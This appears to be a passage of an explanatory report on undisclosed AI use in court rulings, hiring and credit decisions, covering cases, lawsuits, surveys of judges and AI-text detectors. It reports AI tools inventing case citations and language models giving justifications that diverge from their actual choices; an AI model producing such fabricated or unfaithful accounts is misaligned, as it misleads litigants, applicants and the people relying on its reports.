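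In *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided on 30 June 2025, a wife had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly served her with the papers. The trial court refused in an order that relied partly on two cases that did not exist. The appeals judges observed that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order. When the wife pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal, the lawyer's reply brief did not address the point and added eleven more citations that were either invented or irrelevant, including one supporting a demand that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.

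The appeals court threw out the order, sent the case back, and fined the lawyer $2,500. Without an admission, the court inferred from the irregularities that someone had used generative AI. That inference is stronger because the same lawyer later filed a brief with the same kind of error.

This case is harder to audit than the Mississippi one because the trial judge could truthfully deny using AI. A search of the court's computers would find no chatbot session, only a document that came from outside. The drafts and prompts would be in a private law office, where rules on lawyers' confidential work protect much of the material. The order's reasons came from one of the parties, perhaps by way of a language model, but the wife received them as the reasons of a neutral court. Courts issued parties' reasons as their own long before AI, but a lawyer who drafts an order with AI may not have read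 the cases either.

### Brazil, India and Argentina

In 2023 a lawyer who had lost a case in Brazil found that a federal judge in the state of Acre had cited nonexistent precedents from one of the country's highest courts. The judge blamed a mistake by an overworked staff member, and the National Council of Justice, which supervises Brazilian judges, opened an inquiry. Judges Wingate and Neals gave similar explanations two years later, saying that a subordinate had used an AI tool before the judge signed the order.

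A junior civil judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, cited four non-existent judgments in an August 2025 order in a property dispute. The judge told the state's High Court that they had personally used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the citations were real. The High Court accepted that this was an honest mistake and let the order stand because the legal principles in it were correct. In February 2026, however, the Supreme Court of India said that a decision based on fake judgments would amount to misconduct and was not a mere error.

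The two Indian courts addressed different questions. The High Court asked whether the result was right, so a false citation matters there only if the conclusion depends on it. The Supreme Court asked how the judge had reached the result. Evidence of AI use may be decisive for the second question even if it is irrelevant to the first.

AI use can be detected even when the AI has invented nothing, as in a case from Argentina. In June 2025 a judge in the province of Chubut convicted a man of theft, and the written judgment contained a stray line introducing a section as re-edited, "without citations and ready to copy and paste". The line was evidently part of a chatbot's reply to its user. The appeals judges noticed it, annulled the conviction in October and ordered a new trial before a different judge. They could not tell how much of the reasoning was the original judge's own. A leftover line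 like this is better proof of AI use than a false citation, since a person drafting a judgment would have no reason to write it.

### A tribunal judge who disclosed it

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, stated in the decision itself that he had used AI to summarise the documents. The dispute was over the disclosure of documents, and he decided it on paper, without a hearing. The tool was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, in the version available on the judiciary's own system. McNall said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and not used the tool for legal research. He described the weighing of the arguments as entirely his own. He considered the case suitable for this use of AI because he had heard no witnesses and did not have to decide whether anybody was honest.

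English guidance did not require this disclosure, which identifies the tool, the task and the limits. That is more than either American judge disclosed before the Senate asked. A party who suspected that a summary had missed something would know where to look. But the disclosure is the judge's own account, and the decision does not include the summaries. Omissions from a summary can influence a judge, who may not notice them even after checking that each statement in it is accurate.

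### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Except for McNall's decision, all these cases came to light because the AI text had a visible fault. If AI drafts a sound order, nobody finds out. Even a faulty order is caught only if someone notices the fault and has a reason to complain. The Mississippi attorney general's office represented the losing party and had lawyers to check every name in the order. A tenant without a lawyer who loses an eviction case probably won't look up the citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check any adverse decision for hallucinations, which is cheaper than an appeal, but winners have no such incentive.

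The number of known incidents is therefore weak evidence of how often judges use AI or how well it works. Suppose judges issue 10,000 orders with AI help and 1 per cent cite an invented case. That makes 100 faulty orders, the same number as if they issued only 1,000 such orders and 10 per cent were faulty. If 1 in 20 faulty orders is discovered, five would reach the newspapers either way, even though AI drafting is ten times as common in the first scenario and its error rate is a tenth as high.

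Official statistics do not fill the gap. The federal courts' administrative office told Grassley, in a passage quoted in the same blog post, that it knew "anecdotally" of incidents involving AI in court filings and did not systematically track judges' responses to them nationally. Open disclosures like McNall's add cases without errors, but they probably overrepresent careful judges, who have less to fear from disclosing. Interviews and surveys in which judges discuss their AI use probably have the same bias. One judge who gave such an interview drew a wary comment from the Fifth Circuit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

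Wingate's and Neals's admissions establish that federal courts have issued AI-assisted rulings without the review that was supposed to catch their errors. Both judges corrected the text quickly and left the cause out of the public record. These cases cannot show that AI drafts are worse than those of clerks and interns working unaided, because nobody has counted the errors in a comparable set of orders written without AI. To estimate how common the practice is, a researcher would have to choose orders regardless of whether anyone had complained about them.

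## Hidden AI use in hiring and credit decisions

A rejected job applicant has much less to check than someone who loses in court. A court order cites cases and quotes statutes, so a lawyer can check whether any of them are invented. A rejection email usually just thanks the applicant and says the company has chosen other candidates. American employers generally don't have to give rejected applicants a reason. Lenders do have to give reasons when they deny someone credit, but software may choose those reasons too.

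### From a filter to a company's decision

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. A program compares each CV with the advertisement and labels it a strong, good, fair or low match. The recruiter sorts the list by label, reads the first 50 applications and interviews eight people. Once someone accepts the job, the recruiter selects everyone else and sends the standard rejection in the company's name with one click. The hiring record then shows that a recruiter rejected 999 people. That is true in a sense, and the recruiter can honestly say that the software rejected nobody, but no person compared 950 of the applicants with the job.

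*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) points out that a screening system can influence which applications get attention even when recruiters keep formal authority. The researchers tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job. When a model chose between two CVs, the order in which it received them significantly affected its choice. The models' decisions also often diverged from the justifications they gave, so the justification an employer files may not fit the decision. The researchers built both the CVs and the screening system, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often it does at real employers.

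Good figures on real employers are scarce. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with CVs. Half of the employers surveyed said their tools automatically reject "up to 50%" of applications before any human review, but that range includes tools that reject only 1 per cent.

### Mobley v. Workday

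The best-documented dispute about such software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose platform many large employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every application failed. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his claim that the screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, partly because they learn from biased data. His CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could indicate his race and age.

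*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, reports that Mobley applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Judge Rita Lin held that rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that the decisions were automated. But automation doesn't require AI. If Unum had set a rule that applicants must answer "yes" to a question about experience, a program without AI could have rejected Mobley just as fast.

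The number of rejections is also hard to interpret without knowing how well Mobley matched the jobs, which the rejections themselves can't show. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about eight per 100 applications, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If Mobley had an 8 per cent chance of an offer each time, roughly one person in 4,000 would fail 100 times in a row by luck. With a 2 per cent chance, 13 per cent of people would.

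### The vendor as the employer's agent

Workday's main defence has been that it sells software and its customers make the decisions. Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", a business that finds workers for employers. According to the law firm Proskauer, Mobley then added the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that they had handed it part of their own job.

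In July 2024, Lin accepted the agent theory but again rejected the employment-agency theory. American discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to its tools the work of rejecting or advancing candidates. She saw no legal difference between delegating that work to a person and to a program. Workday's website supported Mobley's case because it advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

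At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers could succeed only if they knew about the screening. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable without a rule that covers the vendor. In this example, the employer's hiring record would be wrong even though everyone at the employer believed it.

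Lin used a spreadsheet to illustrate a limit of the agent theory. If an employer sorts applicants by age in Excel and ignores the older ones, Microsoft isn't the employer's agent. Workday wouldn't be an agent either if its software only applied criteria the employer had picked. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of the judgment comes from the software, and applicants cannot see how much does.

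### Where the case stands

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people over 40 could choose to join. Workday had argued that nobody belonged in the group because Workday did not make recommendations. Lin replied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that Workday's skills-matching feature gives employers labels from "strong" to "low", and that someone labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to work out which labels count as recommendations, for instance whether "good" does.

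Two rulings in 2026 allowed most of the case to proceed. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can sue over practices that disproportionately affect older people (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed claims under California law, along with a claim that the software detects signs of disability such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She had earlier rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate.

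In September 2026, the plaintiffs also asked to bring their claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained from the company did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or even that it scored Mobley.

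### The argument that a person still decides

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Its customers switch the AI features on or off and configure them, and recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject. Employers could add that someone has to narrow 1,000 applications to a number that people can read. Without software, a recruiter might read the first 50 to arrive and ignore the rest, which is hardly fairer to those who applied later.

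By Workday's count, the plaintiffs' statements describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, so a rejection sent through Workday is poor evidence that AI scored the applicant. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. That comparison is less useful because most applications fail at any employer. The features could have shifted rejections from younger people to older ones without changing what a typical rejected applicant experienced.

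The argument is strong for an employer that left the features off, and for a recruiter who reads the applications the software labels "low". It is much weaker for the 950 people in the invented example. Somebody decided to read only the top 50, but that was a decision about how to use the list, made before anyone had looked at those applicants. Lin took a similar view, holding that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as a decision in itself when the lender relies heavily on it.

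### The suit over Eightfold's scores

Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, another company that sells hiring software, in California in January 2026. They allege that, without applicants' knowledge, it gathered information about them, some of it from unverified outside sources, and gave employers a score from 0 to 5 for each person's "likelihood of success". Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

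The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers reports used for hiring as well as lending. If a company compiles such a report, the employer must tell the applicant and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must also supply a copy so the applicant can dispute errors. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores are such reports.

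If the plaintiffs are right, they need to show that Eightfold produced the reports and that the plaintiffs never received the required notices. They don't have to prove that the scores were biased or that an employer would have hired them otherwise. In the terms used earlier, they must prove the AI's presence but not its influence. That makes the case easier to prove than Mobley's, though it would do less to reveal how the scores affected anyone. HR Dive described the suit as ongoing in March 2026.

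### How a lender's software picks its reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an applicant to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. Employers mostly face no such requirement. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

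A hypothetical lender uses a model that adds up points for five factors, and it refuses anyone who scores below 630. An applicant scores 570. To find the reasons for the refusal, software compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a comparison group and selects the largest shortfalls. The commentary allows at least two comparison groups: people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants. In this example, the first group averages 640 points and the second 600.

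| Factor | Points compared with people who just passed | Points compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances close to the limit | −38 | −8 |
| Short credit history | −22 | −26 |
| Recent applications for credit | −12 | −9 |
| Payment record | −4 | +3 |
| Income | +6 | +10 |
| Total difference | −70 | −30 |

The notice lists card balances first under the first comparison, but third under the second, where the short credit history comes first. Neither notice is false, but an applicant who wants to know what to fix would get better advice from the first, because matching people who just passed on both balances and history would add 60 points, exactly enough to pass.

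The reasons are faithful here because the model adds up separate points, which many machine-learning models don't do. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only when an applicant has both a short credit history and a new job. A common method called SHAP calculates each factor's contribution by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging the change in the score, so it would assign −20 to each. But removing either factor would restore all 40 points, so the figures understate how much one change would help.

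The reasons given to an applicant can also become inaccurate after the calculation. A lender's software translates each factor into a stock phrase, and if the model uses an unusual factor, the nearest phrase may describe something else. For example, a model might lower someone's score because of the kind of shop they use, while the notice lists "purchasing history". In other cases, a loan officer overrides the model or a fixed rule refuses the applicant first, but the notice still lists the model's largest deductions. The lender may also have updated the model without updating the explanation software.

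*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) proposes one check for language models that help with business finance decisions. Developers reword an input slightly without changing its meaning and see whether the explanation still gives the same weight to the same words. If the weights change, the explanation is clearly unreliable, but a stable explanation may still be wrong, since a faulty translation table would produce the same misleading phrase every time.

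Even an accurate notice can conceal AI involvement. Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons, but not to explain how a factor hurt the applicant or what kind of model weighed it. Someone who reads "length of credit history" cannot tell whether that reason came from a loan officer, a simple points table or a language model.

### The Earnest settlement and the bureau's guidance

In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and had sent refusal notices that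 gave inaccurate reasons. Earnest admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to test its models, adopt written rules for them and report to the state.

The default rate shows why accurate reasons matter. It measures how often other students at the college defaulted, so applicants would not find it in their own bank statements or credit reports. Unless someone told them it was a factor, they could not dispute it as they could a wrong account balance.

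The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed this problem in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest reason on the bureau's sample form is not enough if that is not the real reason.

That guidance now counts for less because the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. They included a 2024 circular that had applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to hiring scores, a theory the Eightfold plaintiffs now have to argue without the bureau's help. But circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance doesn't remove it. Refused applicants can sue under the statute themselves, and states can also act, as Massachusetts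 did.

### What lawsuits can and cannot prove

When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would make a plausible case. Lin's ruling on the night-time email therefore does not establish that AI rejected Mobley. Neither does the provisional approval of the age collective, since the test at that stage is also lenient. News reports often obscure what has been established. Sellers writes that about 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday's software tools", but in the court order that figure is Workday's own estimate of all rejections made using its platform, with or without AI.

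The main advantage of a lawsuit is discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and data. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have turned on AI features and that, with a customer's consent, it can look up the skills label an applicant received. Its contracts normally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, except under a court order. Applicants could not get this information just by asking. Discovery still has gaps, such as the missing age data, although Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages. Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored most of the 15,000, but that evidence would be in records that Workday and its customers hold.

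Much of what discovery produces never becomes public. Courts often let companies mark documents as confidential, and private settlements commonly require silence from both sides. The Earnest settlement is unusual in that a public official published the allegations, but no court tested them because the company settled.

Lawsuits also cover an unrepresentative selection of cases. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and two colleagues, 2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute. Fewer than one in twenty concerned discrimination or systemic bias, while more than a quarter concerned intellectual property. The researchers argue that outcomes depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing laws recognise. In hiring, many applicants do not know that an employer used AI, so they cannot sue over it. Experts cited by Claims Journal give this as one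 possible reason for the small number of suits. New York City requires employers to tell applicants about some automated hiring tools, but most of the country has no such rule.

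## What decision-makers report about their own AI use

Scandals and lawsuits reveal AI use mostly where something went wrong and somebody complained. Researchers can avoid that bias by questioning decision-makers picked at random, but then the results depend on who replies and what they are willing to admit.

### A random sample of federal judges

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed American federal judges about AI in their work. They listed 1,738 active judges, drew 502 at random from four types of court, and emailed them a short questionnaire in December 2025. They asked how often each judge used each of twelve tools, from ChatGPT to the AI features of the legal database Westlaw, and received 112 replies.

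Of those 112 judges, 69 (61.6 per cent) had used at least one of the tools for judicial work, and 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30 per cent. Only 1.8 per cent said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. The same share used it to "make decisions", and 4.5 per cent used it to "inform decisions".

The drafting figure comes from two of the 110 judges who answered that question. Scaled up to all 1,738 judges, that would be about 30, but a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 4 to about 110. The questionnaire also did not ask whether judges told the parties they had used AI, so it measures AI use but not concealment.

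### The judges who did not reply

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which accounts only for chance in picking the sample, not for the 390 judges who never answered. The true share of users among the 502 judges would be 14 per cent if none of those 390 used AI and 91 per cent if all of them did.

Neither extreme is likely, but even a moderate difference in willingness to reply matters. If judges who use AI were twice as likely to answer as those who don't, a result of 62 per cent would mean that about 45 per cent of all judges use it. If they were half as likely, the true figure would be about 76 per cent. Enthusiasts might reply because the subject interests them, while other users might decline because they would rather not discuss it, and nobody knows which group is larger.

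Reply rates also differed between courts.

| Type of judge | Invited | Replied | Reply rate | Use AI weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 33.7% | 32.2% |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 18.1% | 21.9% |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23.6% | 13.9% |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 | 11.8% | too few to say |

Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to reply and were frequent users of AI, which raises the overall figure. But leaving out the appeals judges and weighting the other three groups by their actual size lowers the share of weekly or daily users only from about 22 to 21 per cent. Weighting cannot correct for differences, within each type of court, between the judges who replied and those who didn't.

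Almost nothing can be inferred about the other 171 appeals judges from the six who replied. Three of the six had no official AI policy for their chambers, but with so few replies, the margin of error on that 50% is 39 percentage points either way.

### Answers that contradict each other

Fifteen of the judges who replied ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting, two questions earlier, that they used one or more of the listed tools. Three of them had said they used one every week. Jaitley and colleagues suggest the contradiction came from an oversight, infrequent use, or both. Some judges may also think of AI research in Westlaw as simply using Westlaw. One judge asked whether text prediction counts. Another reported using no AI tools but having a spouse who does and "shares research findings with me".

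Embarrassment is another possible cause. The survey went out six weeks after Judges Wingate and Neals explained their faulty rulings to the Senate, and several respondents mentioned such incidents. One wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. The researchers promised confidentiality but also collected email addresses, so judges had to trust them to keep their answers private.

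Under-reporting matters most for the most sensitive question, which is whether judges use AI to draft orders. If only one in five judges who do so admitted it, a reported 1.8 per cent would mean a true rate of 9 per cent. The survey cannot show whether one in five admitted it or all of them did.

### What judges know about their clerks

A judge's honest answer can also be wrong, because clerks and interns do much of the research and drafting. The judges reported more AI research by others in their chambers (39.8 per cent) than by themselves, and some wrote that they did not know what their staff used. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to overlook their clerks' AI use than to report use that did not happen.

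A third of the judges permit or actively encourage AI use in chambers, 20.4 per cent formally prohibit it, 17.6 per cent discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1 per cent have no official policy. In practice, these categories overlap a good deal. One judge who "prohibits" AI lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw, and another who encourages it forbids AI-generated text in orders and opinions.

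A ban may reduce AI use, but it also gives anyone who breaks it a reason to keep quiet. One judge wrote that staff caught using AI would probably lose their jobs. Judge Neals also had a ban, and the intern who used ChatGPT told nobody. Surveying clerks would therefore be more informative than surveying judges, provided the clerks believed their judge would never see the answers.

### Why people under-report

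Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas looked for it by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and then about their peers'. About 60 per cent said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90 per cent. The two figures should roughly match if everyone is honest and well informed, since each student is also one of the peers.

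The gap does not prove that anyone lied, because students may overestimate how much others use AI, as KQED points out. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports that when the researchers then asked undergraduates to explain the result, the students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. Those answers support the researchers' explanation, but they are students' opinions about why other students answered as they did.

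People can also overstate their AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agrees with an interviewer that the setting matters and that workers whose employers want them to use AI might exaggerate how much they do. An official whose department has just paid for an AI assistant may do the same, while a judge who has read about Wingate would probably understate their use, as the students did.

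Other people don't disclose their AI use because they see nothing to report. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers in which reasons for not disclosing included having personally judged the use appropriate and regarding it as normal. Deliberate hiding is also common, at least among chatbot users. In an online survey for *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users said they had kept their use secret from someone. This figure can't be used to estimate how many judges or police officers hide AI use, but it shows that many people will admit past secrecy to a researcher when the person they hid it from isn't listening.

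### The cost of admitting it

People who hide AI use to protect their reputations seem to have judged the risk correctly. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted people who disclosed AI use less than people who did not. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned of AI grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed AI use fell by 20 per cent, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked it, did not remove the penalty. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory also made no difference, according to the journal's summary, *New article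 in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)* (OBHDP).

Percentages like these are hard to compare because they depend on the scale each experiment used. A follow-up, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), reports a standardised figure. The researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. This means that about two-thirds of the people who heard nothing about AI would trust the director more than the average person who did. With only 94 participants, the real effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large, although a second experiment with the same design confirmed the pattern. People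 may also resent a machine's help more with a dismissal letter than with other tasks.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when someone else exposes the AI use, and they conclude that disclosing it may be the better policy. For a person who cares only about reputation, that depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduces trust three times as much as disclosure does, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. For an AI draft without visible errors, the chance is probably far lower.

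Results from other experiments are more mixed. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers trusted news articles less after detailed disclosures of AI use but not after one-line notices. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites an advertising study in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* describes a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosure made summaries of scientific papers seem more trustworthy. When the summaries carried no statement about AI, readers speculated about who had written them.

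One explanation is that writers benefit from silence only while readers assume that a person did the work. Once readers suspect AI everywhere, an honest statement about its use may reassure them. But Schilke and Reimann's 2025 experiments found a penalty even when people already knew that AI was involved, so suspicion can't account for all of the difference. The two researchers say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes routine. The studies also measured different things, such as trust in a manager and trust in a text. None of the experiments described here tested a litigant's trust in a judge.

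### A judge who spoke openly

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas and a co-author of the judges' survey, described the AI he uses to the Washington Post as "just an extra set of eyes" and said he was not relying on it strictly (quoted in Althouse, 2026).

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled on an appeal from one of Judge Rodriguez's decisions, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a case about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's postal votes). In a footnote to her opinion, reprinted by the Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Edith Jones noted that Rodriguez had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI as an aid in a case about Texas election law, and added, "Whether it was this case is uncertain." She quoted Senator Grassley's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment, and wrote that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource theirs. Legal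 Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) objected that the article Jones cited showed Rodriguez using AI responsibly.

The appeals judges had his ruling but did not know whether AI had played a part in it, and they raised the matter only because he had given an interview. A judge who used the same tools and said nothing would have avoided the footnote. There is no evidence that this one footnote has stopped anyone from disclosing AI use, but a cautious judge could easily conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Jones's concern about public confidence also has some basis. An interview about an unnamed case leaves parties unsure whether the case was theirs, whereas the British tax judge McNall disclosed his AI use in the decision sent to the parties.

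### Counting admissions without identifying anyone

Survey researchers use list experiments for questions that people do not want to answer directly. Respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them, not which ones.

Suppose a researcher randomly splits a large group of judges in half and asks each judge how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The first half receives four harmless statements, such as "I have taught a law school class" and "I have read a brief on my phone". The second half receives the same four plus "I have used AI to draft part of an order". A judge who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether they have used AI this way. The first group reports an average of 2.1 and the second 2.3. Because the groups were split at random, the four harmless statements should apply equally often in both, so the extra 0.2 must come from the fifth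 statement. This means that about 20 per cent of the judges have used AI to draft part of an order.

According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the method for questioning AI models, the method assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others and that people report their totals truthfully. Either assumption can fail. A judge to whom all five statements apply would have to confess by answering "five", and might say "four" instead. Researchers can reduce that risk by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person. A statement about AI may also stand out among four trivial ones and make respondents wary. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that techniques meant to reduce social desirability bias can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

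The method also needs far more people than a direct question, because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual totals typically vary by about one, a list experiment with 112 judges would estimate the 20 per cent with a margin of error of 37 points either way, compared with about seven for a direct question. Reducing the list experiment's margin to ten points would take about 1,540 replies, and there are only 1,738 active federal judges. The method would suit police officers or civil servants better, since there are many more of them. Even then, it could not correct for people who ignore the survey or don't know that a subordinate used AI.

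### Government registers

Institutions, as well as individuals, can report their AI use. American federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites a count of more than 3,000 uses for 2025. The requirement does not apply to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies or national-security uses. It also does not cover courts, local police forces or private companies, which are not federal agencies.

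A 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the inventories incomplete or inaccurate even for agencies that must file them (cited in Atkinson and O'Bryan). An outsider therefore can't tell whether a system missing from an inventory is unused, exempt from listing, or left out by mistake.

Even a complete inventory would list uses of AI rather than the decisions they influenced. It might include ChatGPT as a general writing aid without showing that a staff member had used it to pick grants for cancellation, as happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities. Its compilers also have to know about each use, and an employee who pastes a file into a chatbot on a private phone is unlikely to report it. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose comparing what governments disclose with traces of AI writing in the documents they publish, a method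 that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to admit using AI.

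## Detecting AI-written text in official documents

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. It needs only the finished document, so an auditor can run one on thousands of published rulings without questioning the judges. Researchers have run detectors on parliamentary papers, government publications and lawsuits, and the share of text flagged has risen steeply in recent years. Detector results are much weaker evidence against an individual official over a single document, but lawyers have started to use them that way.

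### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and text written by a model tends to use likely words. The detector uses a model to find the probability of each word in the passage, then converts it into bits of surprise. A probability of 1/2 is one bit, 1/4 is two, and 1/8 is three. Four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 average 1.75 bits, while four with 1/2, 1/32, 1/4 and 1/64 average 3.5. If the average falls below a chosen cut-off, the detector labels the passage AI-written. This method can mislabel legal prose written by people, because much of it is predictable boilerplate such as "The motion to dismiss is denied."

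Trained classifiers learn from examples of human and AI text instead. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, use one that is simple enough to follow by hand. Each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, starts with a weight of

(AI count − human count) / (AI count + human count).

A phrase that appears 30 times in the AI examples and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5, and a phrase found only in human examples starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the classifier's mistakes. To judge a new text, the classifier adds up the weights of everything in it, plus a constant, and labels the text as AI-written if the total is zero or more. Anyone accused on this basis can look up which words raised their text's score.

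Pangram, a commercial classifier used in several of the studies below, splits a document into windows, classifies each one and reports what fraction of the text is AI-written. Pangram 4, the current version, also reports an "AI-assisted" fraction. *IdeaLens* (2026) follows Pangram's technical report in counting a document as AI if the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. Under this threshold, a court ruling classified as 30 per cent AI-written, 40 per cent AI-assisted and 30 per cent human counts as AI, so an accuser who quotes only the verdict omits that only 30 per cent of the text was classified as AI-written.

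A watermark is a pattern that the company running a model builds into its output. In one well-known scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two random halves before each word, and the model favours words from one half. A human writer without the key will pick favoured words about 50 per cent of the time, so a 200-word passage will contain about 100 of them, give or take 14. A count of 140 would almost never occur by chance. Such a result would be excellent evidence, but Suvanto and colleagues point out that watermarking depends on the company that deploys the model. The auditor also needs a tool that can read the watermark, and finding none proves little, since the official may have used a model without one.

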